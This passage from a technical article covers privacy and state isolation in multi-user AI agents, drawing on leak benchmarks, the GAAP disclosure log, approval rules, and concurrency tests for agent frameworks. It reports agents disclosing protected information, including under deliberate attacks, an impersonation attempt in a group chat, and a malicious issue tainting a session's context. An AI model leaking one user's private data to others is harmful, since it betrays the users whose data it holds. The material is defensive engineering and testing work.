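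A harder problem is deciding what is private when nobody has provided a list. Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues (2026), in *MuPPET*, generated 562 workplace group chats, each with an assistant that speaks for one employee and knows private facts about them. A colleague asks a question that the assistant could answer without revealing those facts. For instance, the assistant could decline extra work on the employee's behalf without mentioning an illness.

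GPT-5.5 leaked information in 27% of group replies, even with a note about who should not receive it. When only one person would see the reply, the rate was 14%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates were 23% and 10%. In a separate test without such a note, GPT-5.5 leaked in 49% of group replies. The strictest privacy instructions reduced this to 9%, but the share of useful answers also fell, from 82% to 66%.

To find out why models leaked, Ruzzetti and colleagues asked them simpler questions about 200 of the conversations, such as who was taking part and who already knew the secret. Smaller Llama models often couldn't identify the participants. Frontier models usually could, but many of their leaks came from misjudging what the whole group should know. In other cases, they answered every question correctly and still leaked the secret. A developer therefore can't rely on asking the model first whether it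 may share something.

*CoSec* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested complete agents with files, memory and tools in 208 scenarios. Whether an agent may share something depends on who asks, who owns the data, which group it came from, where it would go and who currently belongs to each group. Across 13 combinations of model and agent software, agents disclosed protected information in 29% to 96% of trials, though they usually also finished the legitimate task. The scenarios include deliberate attacks, so these rates don't describe ordinary use.

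GPT-5.6 Sol almost never leaked the guarded resource in the 26-model study, but it disclosed protected information in 41% of trials with the agent program Codex and in 55% with another, Hermes. The tests differ in many ways, but refusing to reveal one known secret in a chat is probably much easier than keeping track of many items across files and memory.

Changes to a group caused many of the failures. Agents disclosed protected information in 72% of trials after two communities merged, compared with 47% after a member left. Under CoSec's rules, a merger doesn't by itself entitle each side to the other's old secrets. The most common failure after such changes, at 30% of those Chen and colleagues classified, was that the agent continued an earlier job as if the old boundaries still applied.

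With the model DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, a written reminder to respect boundaries cut disclosures from 83% to 59% in the agent program OpenClaw, but disclosures stayed at 96% in Hermes. Some of OpenClaw's refusals repeated protected details.

A shared memory system also has to delete information when users ask it to. *GateMem* (2026) tests memory systems in simulated hospitals, offices, schools and households, with 2,218 checks. In the medical setting, for example, a relative may learn when an appointment is but not the result of a lab test. Other checks ask for a detail after someone has told the system to delete it. No method did well at all three tasks of giving useful answers, withholding restricted information and forgetting deleted details. Putting the whole history in the prompt often gave the best overall result, but it used many more tokens.

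These results are a good reason to enforce access outside the model. *Harness-MU* (2026) describes a layer that answers each user separately and replaces any reply containing protected text with a standard refusal. Exact text matching would miss a paraphrase, so it works better as a last check than as the main one. The system also tells the model not to say "Only Alice has access to that", because that refusal reveals that Alice has access.

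### Carrying restrictions from one task to the next

A reader list is of little use if the software forgets it when the task ends. Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, built a system called GAAP (Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy) that keeps three records between tasks:

- The *private data store* holds items such as a date of birth. The model sees the items' names, but it sees their values only if the user permits this.
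- The *permission store* records whether a particular item may go to a particular outside party, such as an airline or an email address.
- The *disclosure log* records which items have already gone to whom.

The model writes a program for the task instead of calling tools directly, and GAAP tracks how private data moves through that program. Before a call sends a private data item to an outside party, GAAP checks for a stored permission. If there is none, it prompts the user and normally saves the answer.

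GAAP uses the log when data it has shared might come back in a later task. Suppose Alice lets her agent give an airline her passport number at check-in. A week later, in a separate task, the agent fetches her booking confirmation from the airline and prepares to send it to a hotel. The confirmation might include the passport number. Because the log records that the airline has the number, GAAP treats the confirmation as if it contains it and asks Alice before sending it to the hotel. According to Stanley and colleagues, FIDES tracks such restrictions only within a single task.

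Treating everything an airline returns as sensitive would produce a lot of questions, so developers can add notes about each tool, for instance that a service never sends passwords back. These notes have to be correct because GAAP drops restrictions based on them.

If Alice permits a disclosure "just once", GAAP prompts her again next time but keeps the disclosure in its log. She can also withdraw a saved permission. It makes sense to keep the log entry even then, because the airline still has her passport number.

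GAAP blocked all the data disclosure attacks in Stanley and colleagues' evaluation. It doesn't protect private data that users type into their prompts, and it doesn't aim to protect data integrity, so Bob's definition of "last year" could still make Carol's answer wrong.

The design assumes that each user decides what happens to their own data. A team could extend it by treating every colleague as an outside party. Alice's figures would then reach Bob only with her permission. If Bob's assistant later prepared to send them to Carol, the log would show that they came from Alice, and the software could ask her again. This would work only if all the team's assistants used the same log.

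### Who may approve an action in a shared session?

In a private session, the approver is normally the user. A group channel has several people in it, so binding an approval to the session isn't enough. For example, Bob might ask the team's assistant to email Alice's budget to a supplier.

| Who may approve | What the rule permits | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| The requester | Bob can send the budget at once, without asking Alice | Carol can't approve Bob's request for him |
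| The data's owner | Alice can release her budget, even if Bob has changed his mind | Bob can't release it, and has to wait if Alice is away |
| Any member | Carol can approve when Alice and Bob are busy | Only people outside the group |

The any-member rule gets riskier as the group grows. Suppose 20 members see a prompt, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly allowing a harmful request. If a refusal leaves the prompt open for others, the chance that at least one member allows it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Letting the first refusal close the prompt would lower that chance a lot. The rule is still reasonable for actions that are easy to undo and reveal nothing new, such as moving a shared meeting.

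For anything else, who must approve an action should depend on what it does. If it releases data, every owner whose list leaves out a recipient should agree. If it uses someone's account, that person should agree too. Sending Alice's budget from Bob's account needs approval from both. Owners can name a deputy in advance so work doesn't stop when they are away.

Microsoft's email example is less strict. Before the agent sends Marco a reply based on Priya's figures, the software asks Alex for approval, even though the figures came from Priya. This matches how email works, since anyone who receives a message can forward it. This approach is probably fine between colleagues who trust each other, but not for sharing someone's salary or diagnosis.

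Ownership is a better basis than seniority for deciding who may approve sharing. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* uses a fixed ranking of users in one of its tests, but recommends that real systems base authority on ownership, delegation and consent. A variation of the test gave the highest authority to people with junior job titles and told the models to ignore titles. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points, while the other three models' accuracy hardly changed. The software, not the model, should therefore determine who may approve sharing.

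It also has to verify who is answering. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes a personal agent called Liv in a group chat, where one member posed as Liv's owner to authorise an action. Liv detected the impersonation from the message's metadata. In the same study, the owner's mother had agreed to Liv's presence, but nobody had explained that the owner's server could store every message and image. The group needs to agree separately on whether the assistant may be present and whether it may keep what they say.

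An approval prompt can leak data too. If it shows Bob's draft email to the whole channel, everyone sees Alice's budget before she decides whether to approve it. The software should show the contents only to people who may already read them, and tell the others only that a request is waiting.

Afterwards, the group may need to find out who allowed what. Reid and colleagues recommend that an agent with several users record which of them authorised each task. *MPAC* (2026), a protocol for agents that work for different people or organisations, goes further by requiring that every party be able to check who made a decision and on what basis. This is especially important when no one in the group has authority over all the others.

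If Alice chooses "always allow" (a standing grant) for posting her budget updates in a group channel, she is agreeing to share them with its current members. When someone new joins, the software should ask her again before it posts the next update.

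## How can state be scoped, and how can the scoping be tested?

Whether a scope covers one person or a whole group channel, the software has to keep each piece of state where only requests from that scope can reach it. Developers commonly do this in four ways, and users still share something in each.

| Design | What it isolates | What users still share | Cost | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
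| New agent object per request | The agent's fields and everything its factory creates | Global variables, connections, tools created elsewhere | Building the objects each time | Creating tools or workflow steps once, outside the factory |
| Shared agent, separate session state | Everything in the session's state object | The agent, its middleware and its tools | Reading and writing storage for every request | Leaving one changeable field in the shared code |
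| One object per session | The object's fields, for as long as it lives | The process's memory and connections | Memory for idle sessions | Keeping the label only in the object, so a restart erases it |
| One process or container per tenant | Memory, and usually files and credentials | Saved state, the model provider, and everything among the tenant's own users | Machines that mostly wait | Assuming that it separates Alice from Bob |

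### What each design leaves shared

A *factory* is a function that builds a new object each time the program calls it. Agno adopted a form of this in January 2026. According to *Per-request isolation delivers safer concurrency and simpler multi-tenant operations* (Agno, 2026), each request now runs on a deep copy of the agent, which includes copies of the objects inside it. Database connections, models and MCP tools stay shared to save time and money, so faults in them can still affect several runs. Two months later, *Keep agents moving in parallel MCP tool calls without session conflicts* (Agno, 2026) announced a fix for a race condition in the MCP tools, where parallel calls each opened their own session with the tool server and left the agent stuck.

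A context label has to outlast the request, so a service with a factory still has to load each session's state from somewhere. The first two designs therefore work best together.

The .NET version of Agent Framework can instead clear the state in shared workflow steps between runs. According to Microsoft's *Resettable executors*, the framework calls each shared step's reset method when a run ends, and it blocks reuse of the workflow if a step has state but no reset method. But it can't verify that the method clears everything, so if a developer adds a field and forgets to clear it, one user's value will carry over to the next user.

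On Cloudflare's platform, a developer can give each session its own agent object. The platform reruns the object's start-up code after every restart. If that code schedules a job, each restart could add a duplicate, and Alice's weekly report might go out three times. According to Cloudflare's *Agents SDK v0.8.0* (2026), jobs on a repeating schedule no longer duplicate by default, but developers have to request the same protection for delayed jobs.

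Running each tenant in a separate process or container also limits the damage from mistakes that the other designs miss, such as storing one customer's data in a global variable, but it usually costs the most. The database company MongoDB cites a price of roughly $0.44 for a four-hour coding session on a persistent virtual machine. At that rate, one machine running all month would cost about $79 per tenant. Suspending idle machines would save much of this, but MongoDB notes that it works only if the state is stored outside the process. The operator then still needs correct scope keys, because a new container can load the wrong tenant's state.

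### A shared agent with separate state

An agent framework advertised as stateless can still mix up state between sessions. Agno's *Run agents and workflows without session complexity* (9 September 2025) announced "fully stateless" agents. Agno told developers that tools should no longer read `agent.session_state`, which now held only the starting values. The advisory about the race condition came seven weeks later and covered versions from 2.0.0, the first "stateless" release. According to GitLab's Advisory Database, the software could save one session's state under another session, so restarting the server would not have repaired the damage.

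One request in this design could look like this:

```python
async def handle(request):
    user = verify_login(request)
    if user is None:
        raise Refused("no identity")

    # Separate fields, never one joined string
    key = (user.tenant, user.id, request.session_id)

    async with queue_for(key):           # other sessions carry on
        state = await store.load(key)    # error if there is none
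        try:
            return await agent.run(request.message, state)
        finally:
            await store.save(key, state)
```

If Bob sends Alice's session identifier, the key still contains his own user identifier, so the store finds no match and raises an error. It must not create a clean state, because an old conversation might then continue without its label. Only a separate request for a new session should create state. Microsoft's *Security considerations* recommends that the server generate session identifiers from secure random values. For a group channel, the key would contain the channel's identifier instead of the user's, after a check that the user is a member.

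AgentScope's *Context & AgentState* describes much the same sequence, with state stored under the user and session identifiers. But the user identifier may be empty, and a call without a session identifier uses a default one. This is convenient on a laptop, but in a shared service the application has to refuse such requests before they reach the agent, or they will all share one state.

Deletion requests also need to be scoped. According to Releasebot, version 1.28.0 of Agent Framework for .NET, from November 2026, fixed a function that clears a user's memories so that it raises an error if every scope identifier is blank. Before the fix, the function could have sent a request to delete memories without specifying whose.

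The code saves the state even if the run fails, but not if the server crashes. AgentScope normally writes to storage once per call, so a crash loses the new messages and the new label together, which is safe. With service-side history, the provider may already have the malicious issue while the saved label is still clean. To prevent this, the software should save the more restrictive label before it sends the text to the model.

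### Why runs of the same session have to queue

If Alice sends messages from her laptop and her phone, two runs of the same session can start at the same time. Keeping her state separate from Bob's doesn't prevent this. Microsoft (2026) leaves it to the application to control such overlaps when one session continues across a web client and Telegram.

| Step | Run from the laptop | Run from the phone | Saved label |
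|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loads the label | Loads the label | trusted, public |
| 2 | Reads the malicious issue | Reads `.env` | trusted, public |
| 3 | Saves "untrusted, public" | Still running | untrusted, public |
| 4 | Finished | Saves "trusted, private" | trusted, private |

The label should now be untrusted and private, but the phone's run started from an old copy and overwrote the other run's change. Programmers call this a lost update. If the provider's history contains both texts, the assistant may write files again while the issue is still in its context.

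AgentScope prevents this by running calls with the same user and session identifiers one at a time, oldest first. All other calls run in parallel. Each queued call has to wait its turn before loading the state. Otherwise, it could load an old copy, wait, and then overwrite the previous call's change.

A lock alone wouldn't guarantee that messages run in the order they were sent. If Alice writes "Remove the client's name from the draft" and then "Post it", the second message must not run first.

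A request to stop can't wait in this queue, because it would take effect only after the run had finished. AgentScope sends it separately to the chosen session, and the agent checks for it before each step. AgentScope doesn't save the request, so if the server crashes and another resumes the session, Alice may have to press "Stop" again.

AgentScope's diagram shows the queue inside the agent object, so two servers that share saved state presumably have separate queues. abi-core warns that two servers can race on one session's context. It stores each field separately, which protects changes to different fields, but if both servers write to the same field, the last write replaces the earlier one. A context label is a single field and each update depends on its previous value, so storing fields separately doesn't protect it.

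A service with several servers therefore needs a lock in the shared store, or a version number that makes an outdated save fail. The version number protects the label but can't undo an action, and a tool may already have posted the comment by the time the save fails.

### Agent Framework's authorization scopes

Since October 2026, Agent Framework's AG-UI package has required developers to either supply a scope function or declare `single_user=True`. The resulting scope applies to approvals, saved conversations, internal sessions and workflows.

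Microsoft warns that a login check elsewhere in the endpoint isn't enough. The check can reject users who aren't logged in, but it doesn't determine whose state the package loads. If the scope function returns nothing or an empty string, the request fails before the package reads any approvals or saved conversations.

The November rule binds a live workflow agent to the first scope that runs it, so if Alice used the workflow first, Bob gets the error `WORKFLOW_SCOPE_CONFLICT`. To serve both, the developer has to supply a factory that builds a new workflow for each scope and conversation. The error is inconvenient for Bob, but the developer will find out about the problem quickly.

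Microsoft lists several things this check does not cover:

- Saved state can still cross when a factory loads it into new objects. The factory receives only the thread identifier, so if Alice and Bob both have a `thread-1` and the factory looks up old state by that name alone, Bob may get Alice's history. Microsoft's own checkpoints restore only for the scope and thread that saved them.
- The check covers only the framework's standard agent step. If a developer writes a different step with a `last_document` field, users can still share that field.
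- Two sessions can share state outside their session objects, such as a dictionary or a provider's conversation identifier.
- An agent may reach a shared workflow through a tool. The package rejects an agent that openly lists a workflow agent as a tool. It doesn't detect one that another component adds while preparing a run, or one that the developer's own tool function calls.

The package also doesn't coordinate runs between servers. On one server, it can reject a second request that would change a conversation while a run is in progress, but only if the developer has set runs to continue after the browser disconnects. Otherwise, the last write overwrites any earlier ones.

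### Forcing two users to collide

A test for leaks has to start the service as it starts in production and send requests from two users through it. If the test creates a new agent for each user, it may remove the sharing it is supposed to find.

The test also has to control when the runs overlap. A stand-in for the model can hold Alice's run at a chosen point:

```python
alice_waiting, bob_done = asyncio.Event(), asyncio.Event()

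async def fake_model(prompt):
    if "ALICE-TEST" in prompt:
        alice_waiting.set()      # Alice's run has reached the model
        await bob_done.wait()    # hold it here until Bob has finished
    return scripted_answer(prompt)
```

The test starts Alice's run, waits for `alice_waiting`, completes Bob's run, sets `bob_done` and checks what Alice's tools did. The stand-in recognises Alice by text in her message because the field that stores the current user may be wrong. The test also needs a time limit, since a service with one lock for all users would never finish Bob's run.

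If each run has nine steps, like the median session in *Held While Waiting*, two runs can interleave in C(18, 9) = 48,620 ways. At 10 milliseconds each, testing them all takes about eight minutes. A faster test pauses Alice's run at one point and runs all of Bob's steps there, repeating this for each of the ten points before, between and after her steps. This would catch the `current_user` mistake and the label reset, but not a fault like GitHub's, which occurs only when control switches back and forth several times.

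Without forced timing, a fault that appears in 1% of overlapping runs takes 299 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once.

### What the tests should check

To find leaked data, a tester can plant a different random marker in each place where Alice's data is stored, such as a file, a memory and a hidden tool result. If a marker turns up in Bob's session, it shows where the data leaked from. The search should cover everything his session touched, including the model's input, the tool arguments and the saved state. A real model might paraphrase Alice's data or leave it out of the answer, so checking only the answer would miss many leaks.

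Markers don't detect a leaked label or grant, because neither contains Alice's text. For those, the test has to check what the software allows. After Alice's session reads `.env`, Bob's harmless comment should still go through. After Alice chooses "always allow", Bob's next comment should still need his approval.

To test approvals, the test holds one of Alice's tool calls for approval and tries to release it with Bob's login, from Alice's other conversation, with changed arguments, and with no login. A stand-in tool that records its calls can confirm that nothing ran. These failed attempts must not use up Alice's approval, so she should still be able to release the call afterwards, but only once. Bob should get the same error for the identifier of Alice's pending approval as for an invented one, or he can find out which approvals exist.

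A test for session identity drift can use a stand-in for the provider that returns a new response identifier on every turn, and check that the label never becomes less restrictive. The test should also include scopes with similar names, such as `Team-A`, `team-a` and `team a`. According to Releasebot, version 1.24.0 of Agent Framework changed its Redis memory component to keep differences in case and punctuation, so earlier versions may have confused such names.

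A restart test should kill the server without warning, because an orderly shutdown may save state that a crash would lose. After the restart, the label and the pending approval should still be there, and each scheduled job should exist only once. An upgrade needs a similar test with old and new servers running together. Agent Framework 1.22.0 can write messages and session records that earlier versions can't read, so Microsoft warns against running old and new versions on the same affected store.

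The broadest test applies the definition of noninterference directly by running a sequence of Alice's and Bob's actions, repeating it without Bob's, and comparing what Alice observes. Both runs need the same model answers, clock and random identifiers, or harmless differences between them will hide leaks. A program can generate thousands of sequences. When a sequence fails, the program can remove actions one at a time until it finds the shortest sequence that still fails. The test can reveal leaks that nobody thought to look for, but only those that pass through the tools and caches it includes.

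### Finding the shared part

Once a test fails, the developer has to find out what the users share. A report on Agno's forum, *Session state contamination happening in concurrent agno agent instants*, shows how to narrow it down. The developer arun477 ran several agents at once in Celery, which hands jobs to background workers. The agents were separate objects with different session identifiers, but they saved their data in one SQLite database. Two sessions usually ended up with the same session state, but their chat histories stayed separate.

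The clean chat histories suggest that the session identifiers were correct, at least for messages. The mix-up disappeared when arun477 ran the workers as separate processes instead of threads, which suggests that the cause was in the process's memory rather than the database. Since each session already had its own agent object, the cause was probably something the objects shared, such as a global variable or one dictionary passed to both.

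Celery normally reuses its worker processes for one job after another. If it did so here, state left over from an earlier job could still have leaked between sessions. The absence of such leaks suggests that the fault occurred only when two jobs overlapped. The forum thread doesn't give a date or a cause, so it isn't clear whether this was the fault in the October 2025 advisory, although the symptoms are similar.

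The same method works for other leaks if the developer changes one thing at a time:

| Change | If the leak stops, look for |
|---|---|
| Use separate processes instead of threads | State in the process's memory |
| Build a new agent for each request | A field in the agent or its middleware |
| Run the requests one after another | A fault that needs overlapping runs |
| Give each user an empty store | A wrong or incomplete scope key |
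| Open a new connection for each tool call | State in a connection or on the tool server |

A change can also hide a leak by altering the timing, so the forced pauses should stay in place throughout.

### Local development, memory and lost conversations

Strict scoping makes local development less convenient. Setting `single_user=True` largely solves that, but someone may copy it into a shared service. Microsoft's quick-start code includes the setting, with a comment that it is for local or single-user use only. A start-up check that rejects the setting if the server has user logins would be safer than a comment.

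Memory use depends on the design. The Agno maintainer who answered chroteus warned that building an agent for each request could use more memory, but expected Python to free it quickly unless many requests ran at once. AgentScope warns that its shared agent keeps a cache that grows with every session it serves. The project considers this growth negligible for hundreds of sessions and suggests a factory with a limited pool of agents for millions.

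Suppose an agent object takes 1 megabyte and a session's state takes 50 kilobytes. A thousand requests in progress would need 1 gigabyte for their agents, while a million cached sessions would need 50 gigabytes for their state. A factory can therefore use less memory than a shared agent. The service can also remove idle sessions from memory, as long as it saves each label with its conversation.

The most serious objection to scoping is that it can break continuity, and users notice when an assistant forgets them. With `single_user=True`, the AG-UI package creates a new scope each time the server registers the endpoint, so conversations saved before a restart are no longer reachable. A developer can avoid this by supplying a fixed scope name. The Redis change was more disruptive because operators had to delete the old search index and its data, then load everything again.

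These losses are usually worth accepting, because users will complain about a lost conversation and can often start again, but may never find out that their data has leaked. Operators who can't accept the losses yet can temporarily use an option in the AG-UI package that keeps the old memory keys, which are based on the thread identifier alone. Microsoft warns that this option turns off the separation between scopes for stored memories and isn't safe for a service with several tenants.
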